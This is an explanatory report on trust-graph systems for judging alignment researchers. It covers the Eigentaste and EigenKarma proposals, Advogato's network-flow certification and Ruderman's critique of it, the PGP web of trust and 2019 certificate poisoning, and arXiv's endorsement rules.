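The first question is about taste in people and research. Ana gives an upper and a lower bound on the probability that someone has good taste in the people, strategies and research that reduce the risk of catastrophe, if Boris gives that person his highest rating on this same question. The definition is circular, since good judges are those who recognise other good judges, but an EigenTrust calculation can resolve this by passing trust from one rater to the next.

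The second question is about Boris's own research agenda. Ana estimates the following ratio, again with two bounds:

P(doom by 2200 | the agenda continues) / P(doom by 2200 | the agenda stops)

"Doom" means an existential catastrophe. A ratio below 1 means the agenda reduces the risk, and a ratio above 1 means it increases the risk. The proposal calls the question about taste transitive because the calculation passes those answers on from person to person, and it calls the question about doom terminal because its answers are the end product.

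The proposal did not fully specify how to combine the answers, but the obvious way is to weight each rater's view of an agenda by that rater's score for taste. Suppose Boris and Dev both rate Clara's agenda, and Boris has four times Dev's score for taste. Boris puts the ratio at 0.998 and Dev at 1.004. A simple average gives 1.001, which suggests that Clara's work is slightly harmful, but the weighted average of 0.9992 suggests that it helps.

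Separating the questions removes a weakness seen in the EigenTrust simulations, where spies earned trust by sending good files and then passed that trust to accomplices. Under Eigentaste, a researcher who writes excellent papers but habitually recommends weak friends could get a good rating for his agenda and a poor one for taste. He might win a grant, but his recommendations would do little for his friends. Someone who no longer does research but reliably spots good people could have the opposite ratings. This works only if raters can tell the two qualities apart, and one EigenKarma reader had complained that he did not even know how other people voted.

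The agenda question also lets raters record a negative opinion, which EigenTrust's normalised scores do not allow. A rater who agrees with Buck Shlegeris that interpretability research has probably been bad for safety overall could give an interpretability agenda a ratio above 1.

But the numbers would be very hard to estimate. If the total risk were 20 per cent and one person's work reduced it by a hundredth of a percentage point, the ratio would be 0.9995. Few people could confidently say whether the right figure was 0.9995 or 0.9999, and an honest range would often include 1.

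Researchers disagree even about which of two proposals is better, a question they would probably answer more consistently than how far each one changes the chance of catastrophe. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a test built from pairs of AI safety proposals that experienced researchers had compared. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and the test kept only judgements they held with strong confidence. Even so, the paper estimates agreement at 77 per cent, where guessing would produce 50. Anthropic's Fable 5 model scored 60 per cent on the same test, so such a model could not simply replace the raters.

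### Invitations, public ratings and abstentions

Eigentaste would start with a group of highly skilled people who disagree about how hard alignment is and which approaches might work. They would invite others they considered competent, who would also rate people and be rated. Invitations make fake accounts harder to introduce, because an attacker first has to persuade a participant to invite one.

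Someone still has to choose the first group, however, and that group's ratings strongly influence everyone else's scores. The donor doubted his own ability to choose. When another commenter suggested asking ten wise people for nominations, he replied that he could probably find ten but would mostly be following consensus opinion. A trust graph would let him avoid judging individual researchers, but he would still have to decide whose judgment to trust.

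The proposer wanted to publish the results so that other funders could use them. Raters would choose who could see each review: everyone on the internet, the other participants, only the administrators and the person reviewed, or only the administrators. Raters could also ask for a review to be deleted.

Another developer in the thread argued that making ratings public would give people a reason to rate carefully. Since participants rate one another on their taste in people, someone who endorses only friends publicly shows poor taste and may lose standing. Profiles could also show whether a person had strongly endorsed themselves. Public ratings could plausibly deter obvious favouritism, but they give less protection against well-presented but mistaken research, because endorsing it will look sensible for years.

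The same developer proposed abstention endorsements for people who know only a few others. In EigenTrust, a rater who endorses only Clara gives her all his trust. With an abstention, he might give Clara a fifth of it and return the rest to all participants in proportion to their current scores. The returned trust raises every score by the same percentage, so it doesn't change anyone's relative position. By contrast, the black hole that Buzzanca and colleagues proposed for EigenTrust distributes withheld trust at random. A newcomer with a score of zero gains nothing from an abstention, because the returned trust is shared in proportion to current scores.

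### Popularity and Goodhart's law

Critics of both EigenKarma and the fellowship cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to raise it. Forum points are a fairly good guide to what readers like, partly because people gain so little from having them. One reader of the EigenKarma proposal warned that the system would give people a reason to game them.

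Karlsson doubted that this would do much harm. He argued that a person could earn his trust only by doing things that he or the people he trusted found valuable. Another reader replied that trusted people can be fooled too. Karlsson's argument is strongest when readers can judge the value of something themselves. A grant applicant has to convince readers that research will be useful later, and may find it easier to improve the presentation than the research.

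The fellowship offered a much bigger prize. One commenter on *Alignment Fellowship* thought the vote might work once, but that people would learn to game it if it were repeated. The commenter also thought it would damage LessWrong's discussions, because some people would join only to promote themselves. Another said the plan "replaces applications with promotion", and that researchers who won nothing would still lose time to campaigning. The donor had wanted researchers to stop worrying about how others judged them, but a public vote could easily make them worry more.

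The second of these commenters also warned of Goodhart's curse, which affects a contest even if everyone behaves honestly. The people with the highest scores tend to be those whom the raters overestimated. Suppose each score is true ability plus an error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Then people who score far above average are, on average, only half as far above average in ability. The problem is worse when a contest picks three winners from a large field than when it funds many people.

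The same commenter nevertheless preferred Eigentaste to the vote, because it would rely more on highly trusted researchers and less on many poorly informed voters. Applicants would gain less from mass campaigning but have more reason to court the few people with high scores. Others wanted to avoid a public contest by using prediction markets, secret nominators or a single trusted grantmaker.

### Closed circles and newcomers

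A mathematician on the EA Forum feared that EigenKarma would increase gatekeeping whichever way a forum used it. If the moderators' trust decided what everyone saw, dissenting views would disappear. If each user's own trust decided, opposing groups would stop seeing each other's posts. In both cases, nobody would trust new users, so nobody would see their posts.

One defender said that EigenKarma would create bubbles only if a site used it to hide posts, not if it merely displayed scores beside usernames. Another thought that bubbles were sometimes useful, such as when bots or a sudden crowd of new users threatened to overwhelm a forum, and suggested keeping an unfiltered page where people could discover newcomers. A third said that tribalism causes groupthink with or without a trust system. Karlsson guessed that EigenKarma would encourage tribal behaviour less than Twitter does, but was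 unsure and invited criticism.

Displaying a score without hiding anything works well enough on a forum, where an extra post takes readers little time, but it would be less effective in a grant round. A funder with 800 applications and time to read 100 carefully will probably start with the highest-scoring ones and may never read the rest, even though nobody has formally excluded them.

The Eigentaste proposal predicts that the system would make cliques visible without favouring them. A map of the ratings could show which groups thought highly of one another, and users could start the calculation from their own ratings to see the field from their own position. The map would probably be useful, but cliques could still gain an advantage. In an EigenTrust calculation, two people who endorse only each other can accumulate most of the trust if outsiders endorse even one of them.

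The proposer also said that Eigentaste would put significant weight on newcomers who had impressed someone well known. That would improve on counting votes, since a good student with one well-known supporter could overtake a mediocre but popular writer. It would not help an equally good student who had never met anyone well known.

Relying on one supporter is also risky. An EigenKarma reader asked whether moving 10 per cent of one's direct trust could change one's indirect trust in someone else by more than 20 per cent. It can. If Ana gives Boris a tenth of her trust and he is Clara's only supporter, Clara's score from Ana's point of view falls to zero when Ana moves that tenth to someone else, even if Clara has done nothing.

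### The work of rating

Upvotes take no extra effort, because people cast them anyway. Eigentaste would take much more. If 50 people took part and everyone rated everyone else, each would have to enter 196 numbers (two bounds on two questions for 49 people), plus any comments. In practice they would skip the people they did not know, and the graph would have the most gaps around the people a funder most needed help assessing.

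The proposer admitted that the result might not be much better than asking the Alignment Forum, and that the effort would then be wasted. The donor had liked EigenTrust for some time but had assumed that nobody would bother to fill in the ratings, and thought that grant money could motivate people to do it. But the people with the most to gain from rating are applicants and their friends, who may not be impartial.

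The donor also suggested prefilling the ratings from each person's Alignment Forum upvotes and letting people correct them. Busy participants would probably leave many of these defaults unchanged. The ratings for taste would then partly measure whose posts people had enjoyed, a confusion that Eigentaste's separate questions were supposed to remove. Adding abstentions by default, as the other developer proposed, would at least reduce the weight of ratings that nobody had thought about.

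### Reading other people's trust

The mathematician on the EA Forum also found a privacy leak in EigenKarma. An attacker could open a blank account and upvote one person, Boris, so that all the account's trust in other people would come through him. If Boris had given Clara three times as much trust as Dev, and no one else he trusted had endorsed either, Clara's score would appear three times as high as Dev's. The attacker could repeat this with Clara and gradually map the network.

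Karlsson confirmed that a blank account would see something "pretty similar" to the other user's trust graph. He noted that an attacker could use it to find someone the target trusted who might be easier to compromise. In a grant system, this would help an attacker choose whom to approach for an attack edge. It would also show applicants which reviewers thought little of them.

He did not expect this to cause trouble in the small communities likely to use EigenKarma soon. Another participant argued that the leak would matter less if users knew in advance that their votes were effectively public. A third, who had thought about defences, said the system could make a person's trust graph fairly hard to extract but could not hide it perfectly. He concluded that people should have to opt in and that the system should probably leave out negative votes. One reader recommended work on differential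 privacy, which adds measured random noise to published results so that they reveal little about any one person. Noise strong enough to hide a single endorsement would also blur the scores of newcomers who have only one endorsement.

Eigentaste's option to choose an audience for each review would not fully solve the problem. Users could work out roughly what an administrators-only review said if it still affected the public scores and they could start the calculation from anyone. The administrators would have to leave private reviews out of the public calculation or limit whom users could start from.

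### What anyone tested

The proposer of Eigentaste worked on a site over the following days and sent the donor a demo. It was nearly ready for motivated users, but the wording of its questions still needed work. The proposer intended to run the site whether or not the donor used it to give out money. It doesn't seem to have launched, and there is no sign that anyone has received a grant through it.

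EigenKarma reached trials in real communities, but its developers do not appear to have published any results. Nobody has shown that either system saves grantmakers time, finds good researchers they would have missed, or resists manipulation by people who want the money. The evidence for resistance to attack comes from EigenTrust's simulations of file sharing. The privacy leak is better established, because it follows from how EigenKarma calculates scores and Karlsson confirmed it.

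One reader of *EigenKarma* described a related system used for decisions about money. Members of a popular Russian-language poker forum rated one another from −100 to 100, and the reader found the ratings very useful in deciding whom to lend to or stake in a game. This is one user's recollection, and the forum showed the ratings directly instead of passing trust along a chain. Poker players also find out fairly soon whether a borrower repays, while a funder may wait years to learn whether an alignment researcher deserved a grant.

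## Advogato: certifying free-software developers by network flow

Advogato was a website where developers of free software, which anyone may use, study and change, vouched for one another's standing. The site used their endorsements to calculate who could post. Raph Levien, a doctoral student at Berkeley, launched it in November 1999. Steve Rainwater took over maintaining it in 2007, and it closed in 2016. Unlike EigenKarma and Eigentaste, it had enough users for long enough to show how people use endorsements that have consequences.

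Levien built Advogato for two reasons, according to Salon's *Even better than Slashdot?* (2000). Peer reviewers kept rejecting his papers on trust because he had no hard evidence that his method worked, and he wanted a calmer place for developers to talk than Slashdot, a popular but noisy technology forum. The method came from earlier work on cryptography. In *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, Levien and Aiken (1998) had used network flow to judge whether a cryptographic key belonged to the person named on it.

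Members certified one another at one of three levels: Apprentice, Journeyer or Master. New users could do little except certify others. Once the calculation accepted them, they could post articles and comments and edit software project descriptions. Everyone could see a user's level, which helped project owners decide how far to trust a stranger's code. Levien and Leighton report on their wiki page, *Advogato Trust Metric*, that qualified people routinely got certified within an hour of joining.

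### How trust flows

EigenTrust divides a fixed amount of trust among everyone and produces a score. Advogato sends whole units of trust through the network, and each person either receives one or does not. The calculation has four steps:

1. It starts from fixed seeds. Levien wrote four accounts into the program, including his own.
2. It gives each member a capacity, the largest number of units that can reach that person. Capacity shrinks with distance from the seeds, measured by the shortest chain of certificates.
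3. Each person who receives trust uses one unit to be admitted and can pass the rest to people they have certified.
4. It searches for the flow that admits as many people as possible.

The last step is to solve a standard computer science problem called maximum flow, which also arises in working out how much water a network of pipes can carry. Levien's program connects every person to a common drain by a pipe that can carry one unit. Anyone whose pipe to the drain is full becomes a member.

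The program did this three times, once with only Master certificates, once with Master and Journeyer certificates, and once with all certificates. Each person got the highest level at which a run had admitted them.

Suppose a seed with a capacity of 10 certifies three people, each with a capacity of 3. The seed uses one unit and passes three to each of them. Boris, one of the three, uses one unit for himself and can pass on two. If an attacker fools Boris into certifying 1,000 fake accounts, at most two of them get in, however many times they certify one another, because they all share Boris's two units.

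The same reasoning gives a general limit. Every admitted fake needs one unit, and all those units have to come through honest members who certified a fake. If x is one of those fooled members and c(x) is that member's capacity, then

number of fakes admitted ≤ Σₓ (c(x) − 1)

The formula does not include the number of fake accounts. Three fooled members, each with a capacity of 3, could let in up to six fakes in total, whether the attacker had created ten or ten million.

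However, the limit protects the community better than it protects an individual newcomer. Suppose Boris has also certified Clara, a real developer whom nobody else knows. She competes with 1,000 fakes for two units, and if the program chose at random, her chance of admission would be about 0.2 per cent. Even without an attack, if Boris certifies five excellent students, at least three of them need a certificate from somebody else. A member with a capacity of 1 cannot get anyone admitted, however good their judgement.

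Levien suggested giving the seed a capacity roughly equal to the number of good members, then dividing at each further step by the average number of certificates people issue. The operator therefore has to guess the size of the community. Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, gives Advogato's actual capacities as 800 for the seed, 200 for people one or two steps away and 50 for people three steps away. With those settings, one careless person close to the seed could admit up to 199 fakes, about a quarter of the available places, so the guarantee was much weaker in practice than the case of Boris suggests.

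### Judging everyone at once

In *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, a draft of his thesis, Levien (2004) explains why he judged all the members together. Many earlier methods were "scalar", his term for judging one person at a time by whether the certificates leading to that person were good enough. A scalar rule might admit anyone whom three members had certified. An attacker who fooled three members into certifying one fake could then have the same three certify 10,000 more. The certificates for each fake would look exactly like those for the first, so the rule would have to admit them all.

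Requiring more certificates makes an attack harder, but it also keeps out newcomers who know few people. It doesn't help much as the network grows, because the attacker still needs to fool only a fixed number of members and has more to choose from. Levien argues that no scalar rule can avoid this collapse.

Levien called the alternative a group metric, which admits people from a common supply of trust. Each fake that Boris certifies uses up trust that could have gone to another, so getting one admitted makes it harder to admit the next. PageRank has the same property because a page divides its score among the pages it links to. Levien conjectured that every attack-resistant method must have this property in some form.

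Under a group metric like Advogato's, a new certificate could also redirect a unit of trust and push out a member it did not mention, even if nobody had criticised that member. With most scalar rules, an extra certificate can only help people. Levien said only that extra certificates would not reduce the total number of members. He considered this acceptable for his purpose, and he did not need the program to choose the same people each time it ran. A grant applicant who lost a place this way would have a reasonable complaint, and the funder would struggle to explain the decision.

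### Ruderman's objection

Jesse Ruderman, then a student in San Diego, argued that the metric did not resist attacks as well as Levien believed. He accepted the formula but questioned what it implied about how hard an attack would be.

Levien wanted the damage from an attack to grow in proportion to the effort it required. The formula ensures this only if how hard a member is to fool is roughly proportional to the member's capacity. Ruderman saw little reason to think that someone four steps from the seeds was four times harder to trick than someone five steps away. The same doubt applies to researchers, since a famous professor who endorses former students without checking their recent work may be easier to fool than a cautious postdoc.

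Ruderman also found that an attacker could raise people's capacities during the attack. In his example, the attacker fools one prominent member, whose capacity is 400, and 400 people on the edge of the network, who each have a capacity of 1. If fooling someone takes effort equal to their capacity, the attack takes 800 units of effort. The formula appears to limit the damage to 399 fakes, all admitted through the prominent member, because people with a capacity of 1 have none to pass on.

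The attacker then has the prominent member certify one of his accounts and uses that account to certify all 400 people on the edge. This brings them much closer to the seeds, so their capacities rise from 1 to 25. The formula now allows 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999 fakes for the same effort.

Ruderman summarised the argument in a blog post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, where the attacker persuades the prominent member to certify the 400 people directly. A reader, Matt Brubeck, objected that an attacker might only be able to get certificates for accounts he controlled. Ruderman replied that the attacker could route the certificates through his own account, as in the paper, with at most four times the effort, and Brubeck agreed.

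The objection exposes a gap in the proof, but 9,999 is only the formula's upper limit. Nobody can pass on more trust than they receive, and the prominent member can still pass on only 399 units. To admit the other 9,600 fakes, the 400 people on the edge would need 10,000 units from their honest certifiers, most of whom are themselves far from the seeds and have little to spare. On Advogato, where the seed had a capacity of 800, no attack could have admitted more than 800 accounts in total. Ruderman writes that an attacker's gains can grow with the square of the effort, but that would require a very large network with a lot of unused trust at its edges.

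He preferred PageRank's random walk. If p is the chance that the walk stops at each page and no walk starts at a fake, he proved that

total score of fakes ≤ (1/p − 1) × total score of fooled pages before the attack

With the usual p of 0.15, the multiplier is about 5.7. If the fooled pages held 1 per cent of the total score before the attack, the fakes could end up with at most 5.7 per cent. Since the limit depends on scores before the attack, rearranging the links cannot raise it. The proof still assumes that high-scoring pages are harder or more expensive to fool, which Ruderman found more plausible because popular sites have better defences and charge more for links.

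PageRank also gives two people with identical endorsers identical scores, whereas Advogato's method could certify one but not the other because the units had run out. For a funder who wants equally good applicants to have similar chances, this is a stronger reason to prefer PageRank than the attack on 400 people. The only advantage Ruderman saw in Advogato's method was its yes-or-no answer, which suits decisions such as whether someone may post an article.

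### What members certified

About 18 months after launch, Advogato's trust graph had more than 1,000 active accounts. Levien reported very little spam or trolling and called this strong anecdotal evidence that the method worked. But nobody ran a similar site without the metric for comparison, and a forum for a few thousand programmers was probably a less attractive target than Slashdot. The figures still show that volunteers will build a graph of this size by hand if they get something for it.

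The certificates were less reliable than the calculation. The Salon reporter used free software only occasionally and wrote that the members who had certified her as an Apprentice were "just being kind". Public certificates gave members some reason to endorse carefully, but Ruderman noted that members could also feel pressure to certify friends as Masters.

Somebody registered the name "rms" and claimed to be Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement. According to Ruderman, the account was fake. By December 2004, 288 members had certified it as a Master, the fourth-highest total on the site, and the metric accepted it. One member was fairly sure the account was fake but certified it anyway because he thought the real Stallman deserved the credit.

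Luke Leighton, a member who studied the metric, pointed out that one certificate from a well-placed Master was enough to create another Master, and suggested requiring several. Requiring several would have stopped an attacker who had fooled one careless person, but not an account with 288 certificates. That account's endorsers had all relied on the same famous name, so their agreement added almost no information. A funder could easily prevent this particular mistake by checking applicants' identities.

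MeatballWiki, a site about online communities, reports that spammers broke into a few trusted accounts with weak passwords and used them to certify fake accounts. The formula still limited how many fakes each stolen account could admit, but the spammers did not have to fool anyone into certifying them.

### The member with 150 certificates

Leighton (2019), in *web-of-trust for code reviews to manage trusting dependencies*, recalls that Advogato users publicly demanded the removal of his articles or his certification because they rejected his ideas. He had more than 150 Master certificates, many from well-known developers. Levien refused to intervene because that would have destroyed his impartiality and the system's credibility. He told the complainants to ask all 150 people to withdraw their certificates.

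Leighton concludes that the trust metric worked and that Advogato failed because people would not accept what certified members said. He was the target of the complaints, so his account may leave out reasons unrelated to his ideas. It also doesn't explain why the site lasted until 2016. Interest had been uneven from the beginning. One prolific diarist told Salon in 2000 that friends joined in groups, then drifted away when some of them got bored.

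But other users made the same complaint. The site's FAQ had an entry for people who thought the metric must be broken because it had certified someone they considered a moron. Levien explained on MeatballWiki that the metric was only supposed to determine who belonged to the free-software developer community. He had taken the word "trust" from cryptography, where it had a narrower meaning. Members who saw "Master" beside a name could easily take it as a judgement on everything that person wrote.

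Public endorsements of alignment researchers would invite the same misreading. A researcher might consider a colleague's interpretability experiments careful but believe the whole agenda does harm. If the form offers only one kind of endorsement, she has to withhold it from someone competent or appear to support work she opposes. People could also press her to withdraw an endorsement over something the colleague said about policy. Eigentaste's separate questions would let her record both opinions, though readers might still look only at the names.

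Leighton thought certificates should have expired unless people renewed them, and that Advogato needed a procedure for revoking them. Expiry would remove endorsements that no longer reflected anyone's opinion and let supporters withdraw without a public quarrel. It would also give endorsers more work and give an unpopular researcher's opponents a regular occasion to campaign.

### Levien's later verdict

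Levien's (2009) book chapter *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, which has almost the same title as his thesis, concludes that Advogato's metrics achieved their goals but that a site has to match the metrics' assumptions. The chapter repeats his proof and does not cite Ruderman.

The mismatch he regretted most was that the flow method limited how many attackers got in but not what each could do. Advogato gave each of them full posting rights, so a single attacker could publish unlimited spam or vandalise any number of project descriptions. Some genuine members also posted far more than others wanted to read, and the metric could not filter them out because they really did belong to the community.

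Levien therefore added a separate metric in July 2002, which he describes in *Attack Resistant Trust Metric Metadata HOWTO* (2002). Members rated one another's diaries from 1 to 10. To estimate whether a diary would interest a particular reader, the program followed a random walk along certificates from that reader until it reached someone who had rated the diary, then averaged the ratings from many such walks. Levien thought the metric worked well but never tested it systematically. Ruderman saw a drawback in using the same certificates that determined membership, because this gave people a reason to certify those whose taste in diaries they shared, whether or not they were good programmers.

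Grants of a fixed size would suit the flow method better than posting rights did. If each person admitted receives £50,000 and Boris can let in at most two fakes, his mistake costs no more than £100,000. Levien gave a similar example of a publisher that wanted to give a free book to every free-software developer but could not afford to check them all, and knew that an open web form would attract resellers. The publisher could accept a few books going to the wrong people as long as most real developers got one. But a funder with 60 grants for 800 applicants would have to turn most of them away, and could much less easily accept an arbitrary choice between two people with the same endorsements.

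Levien never used the metric for a giveaway. RChain, a blockchain cooperative, later adopted it for decisions about money, according to RChain's *Trust Ratings*. A member's rating determined the weight of their votes on budgets and rewards. Observers who were verified members could contribute and be paid, but their votes had no weight.

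## Vouching for people: the PGP web of trust and arXiv endorsement

Advogato's members were supposed to vouch for one another's skill as programmers. Users of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an e-mail encryption program from 1991, vouch only that people are who they claim to be. Each user has a public key, which others use to encrypt messages to that user, and a private key, which decrypts them. Most people find each other's public keys on shared key servers, but anyone can upload a key under any name. If Ana downloads a key labelled "Clara" that really belongs to an attacker, the attacker can read whatever she encrypts with it.

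PGP addresses this problem with a web of trust. Boris meets Clara, checks her passport and digitally signs her key to certify that it is hers. Ana's software can then look for a chain of signatures from Ana's key to Clara's.

### Two kinds of trust

*Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) separates two judgements that users make. The first is how sure they are that a key belongs to the person named on it, which they record in the signature. The second is how carefully that person checks other people's identities. Users set this value for each person they know, and it stays on their own computers.

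Suppose Ana has signed Boris's key, Boris has signed Clara's, and Clara has signed Dev's. By default GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP, accepts a key only if the user fully trusts everyone along the chain to check keys carefully, or if at least three separate chains lead to the key. It also rejects chains of more than five keys. If Ana has marked Boris as a careful checker, GnuPG accepts Clara's key. It won't accept Dev's until Ana marks Clara as one too, whatever Boris thinks of Clara. In EigenTrust, Ana's trust in Boris would extend to Clara and Dev without her having to decide anything more.

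This manual step makes fake identities much less useful. An attacker can create thousands of keys and use them all to sign a false key for Clara, but Ana's software ignores signatures from keys she hasn't chosen to rely on. Ulrich and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely for that reason. But they also think judging everybody in the network would be too much work for anyone, so users can make reasonable decisions only about people close to them.

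Users can also protect themselves by requiring several chains to the same key. Jiang, Reeves and Ning, in *Certificate Recommendations to Improve the Robustness of Webs of Trust*, use an earlier proof that if at most n users are malicious, n + 1 chains with no intermediate key in common guarantee that the final key is genuine. Most of the real key collections they examined had too few such chains. The guarantee also assumes that each person has only one key. One attacker can produce three separate chains by persuading three honest people to each sign a different false identity.

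### Identity and competence

Ana can't learn from even the best identity checks whether Clara is a good researcher. Boris looked at Clara's passport but may never have read her papers. A careless scientist with a valid passport can collect as many signatures as a brilliant one. Ana's private setting for Boris doesn't help either, because it rates how carefully he checks identities, not how well he judges research.

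Advogato had the opposite problem with the fake "rms" account, whose endorsers vouched for Richard Stallman's skill without checking that the account was his. A funder needs to know about both skill and identity, and can ask about them separately. Debian, a large volunteer project that produces a free operating system, makes identity a separate requirement. According to Debian's *Key consistency checks*, every member needs a key that others have certified, so that the project can link it to a real person. Wolf and González Quiroga, in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*, report that the open web of trust was not enough for this on its own, so Debian maintains its own curated collection of keys.

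A PGP signature is vaguer than it could be, even as evidence of identity. The standard lets signers choose among four classes to show how thoroughly they checked someone's identity. *Trust transitivity in social networks* found that users universally ignored these classes and that most signatures fell into the generic one. Nobody can tell from a generic signature whether the signer examined a passport or took a friend's word. If a funder added an optional question about how well endorsers knew an applicant's work, many endorsers would probably skip it too.

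Signatures also remain after the circumstances in which people made them have changed. Leiding and Dähn (2016) point out that no earlier method for measuring trust in PGP accounted for whether the e-mail addresses along a chain still worked. An endorsement from someone who left the field years ago would be open to similar doubt.

A system can check people's identities without publishing them. *Anonymous Webs of Trust* (Backes, Lorenz and colleagues) presents a method for proving that a chain of signatures connects a message's sender to its recipient. The recipient learns how long the chain is but not who is on it. A funder could use something similar to let reviewers criticise a proposal anonymously while proving that a seed had endorsed them. In a field as small as alignment, though, people might still guess who wrote a review from its content.

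### The connected core

Most PGP users never became part of a useful network. *PGP Web of Trust Statistics* reports that only about a third of keys had a signature from another key in January 1996. Ulrich and colleagues analysed a complete copy of the key servers' records from December 2009, when the network was much larger.

| Keys in December 2009 | Number |
|---|---|
| All keys on the servers | 2,725,504 |
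| Valid keys that had given or received a valid signature | 325,410 |
| Keys in the mutually connected core | 44,952 |
| Keys outside the core that core members could reach | about 92,000 |
| Keys outside the core with a chain leading into it | about 18,000 |

In the mutually connected core, a chain of signatures led from every key to every other key. The core contained 14 per cent of the keys in the web of trust and less than 2 per cent of all keys on the servers. About 188,000 keys had signed another key or been signed by one but were unreachable from the core.

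A person could join the core by exchanging signatures with just one member, so most people outside it had probably not tried. The German publisher Heise ran a service that checked people's identities and signed their keys. Only 2,578 of the 23,813 keys it had signed were in the core. The owners of most of the others had presumably never signed a core member's key. In a trust graph for grants, a lack of outgoing endorsements would matter less for applicants, who need incoming ones, than for a funder who hoped they would also help assess others.

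Members of the core could not all verify one another either. The average chain between two of them was about six steps, beyond GnuPG's limit of five. Within five steps, the best-connected key could reach about 40,100 others, but three-quarters of keys could reach no more than about 30,500. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers could not see whom each user trusted to check identities. Most keys in the core had only one or two signatures, too few to provide three separate chains.

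Links in the core followed geography closely. Ulrich and colleagues used two algorithms to find communities, groups of keys with many signatures among themselves and few to outsiders. In 47 to 58 per cent of communities, depending on the algorithm, at least 80 per cent of the keys shared a top-level internet domain, such as .de for Germany. Only 4 to 14 per cent of communities were as concentrated in a single organisation's domain, although personal e-mail addresses would have hidden some workplace ties.

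This pattern makes sense because people normally have to meet to check each other's documents. Many did so at key-signing parties, often held after technical conferences. In about 40 per cent of the communities identified by one of the two algorithms, the signatures dated from within a month of each other. If alignment researchers mostly endorsed people they had met, a graph of their endorsements would probably favour those who lived near the main research centres or could afford to travel there.

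*Trust transitivity in social networks* compares two ways of organising a web of trust. One community consisted almost entirely of 287 Austrian keys, with about ten signatures each and no central authority. Another, with 677 keys from many countries, centred on CAcert, which certifies people's identities for free. In the paper's calculations, relying on authorities gave higher average trust and helped people on the fringe of the network whom an authority had checked directly. Relying on communities favoured people with a moderate number of connections. An authority can help newcomers who know nobody, but a single mistake or deception there affects everyone who relies on it.

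Ulrich and colleagues also found that about half of the signatures in the core were mutual, since two people who meet to check passports will naturally sign each other's keys. A tool that flagged mutual endorsements as possible collusion would flag much of this network's honest activity.

The core did not depend on a few hubs. Ulrich and colleagues removed the 240 best-connected keys and still had a core of about 40,000. They had to remove about 5,000 to halve it. The earlier *Macro- and micro-structure of trust networks* found the core more fragile under this kind of attack than a comparable random network, but it used data from when the web of trust was much smaller.

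### Certificate poisoning

In 2019 attackers exploited the fact that anyone could sign anyone else's key and upload the result. Wolf and Ortega-Arjona (2024), in *A Protocol for Solving Certificate Poisoning for the OpenPGP Keyserver Network*, explain how this worked:

1. The attacker creates thousands of throwaway keys, which takes a few minutes.
2. The attacker signs the victim's key with each of them and uploads the signatures to a key server.
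3. The servers copy the signatures to one another.
4. Anyone who looks up the victim's key downloads all the signatures with it.

Each signature adds roughly 500 bytes, so 10,000 of them add about five megabytes to a key that is normally a few kilobytes long. Some programs froze when reading such a key, and others corrupted the user's whole collection of keys. The number of fake signatures alone made the key unusable, even if nobody believed them.

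The operators could not delete the attacker's signatures. They had built the network to resist government censorship, so each server restored missing data from the others and had no procedure for removing anything. A victim could switch to a new key, but the new key would have none of the old key's genuine signatures, and the attacker could poison it too. Wolf and Ortega-Arjona say that few attacks on keys in everyday use are on record, but every key on the network was vulnerable.

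GnuPG's developers responded in July 2019 by making the program ignore other people's signatures on keys from key servers by default. A new server, keys.openpgp.org, left those signatures out and listed only e-mail addresses that their owners had confirmed. These changes stopped the flood, but they also kept people from getting the web of trust's genuine signatures in the usual way. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal avoid the need for signatures by accepting the first key they receive for a contact, and they can warn the user if it changes later. This is convenient, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who is already present at the first contact.

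Wolf and Ortega-Arjona propose keeping the signatures but requiring the key's owner to approve each one before the servers distribute it. In their tests this stopped the attack with only minor changes to the servers and none to users' programs. A commenter on LWN's *OpenPGP certificate flooding* (2019) had made a similar suggestion and noted that it fitted existing good practice, in which signers e-mailed their signatures to the key's owner, who decided whether to upload them.

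Recipients of research endorsements should have the same right to refuse. Under EigenTrust, endorsements from 500 fake accounts would not change Clara's score, but they could make her look like a cheat, and a funder's fraud detector might flag her application. A rival could not frame her this way if endorsements counted only after she accepted them. Acceptance would also make the record more informative, because someone who had accepted 500 endorsements from strangers would find it hard to claim she didn't know about them.

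Requiring consent takes a little of each recipient's time, and people who overlook the request lose endorsements they deserve. It doesn't stop a collusion ring, because the members would gladly accept one another's praise. It also can't work for criticism, because few applicants would agree to publish a bad review of their own work.

### Who can post on arXiv

arXiv is a free online repository where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields post papers, usually before peer review. Since 2004 it has required new authors to have an endorsement before they submit. An endorsement there shows more than a PGP signature but much less than a favourable review. arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or look at the paper, and to check that it suits the subject area. It does not expect them to verify the results.

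For years, an e-mail address at a recognised university or laboratory was usually enough for automatic endorsement. arXiv announced in its *latest news* that this would end on 21 January 2026. According to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's page for mathematicians, authors may now get automatic endorsement if they both have an institutional address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted. Everyone else needs one endorsement from an established author for each category they want to post in. arXiv can later revoke an endorsement.

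The change removed an advantage that had come from affiliation alone. A doctoral student posting a first paper now needs an endorser, just as an independent researcher does. But the student can ask a supervisor, as arXiv recommends, while the independent researcher may have to write to strangers. Some established authors refuse all such requests because they have no time to sort through them.

AI-generated papers are one reason for the stricter rules. The Next Web describes the endorsement requirement as a way to reduce submissions from accounts that exist only to publish AI-generated material. In late 2025, arXiv had already begun limiting computer science review articles and opinion pieces after a flood of AI-generated ones, 404 Media reported.

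arXiv also punishes authors after the fact. In May 2026, Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for anyone whose paper contains clear evidence that they had not checked a language model's output. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include invented references and leftover remarks from the model to the author. After the ban, the author's papers must first pass peer review at a reputable venue. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described the threshold to CERN Courier (2026) as "incontrovertible evidence". A fluent paper with a plausible but false result would not meet it, and an endorser who only skimmed the paper would probably miss the problem as well.

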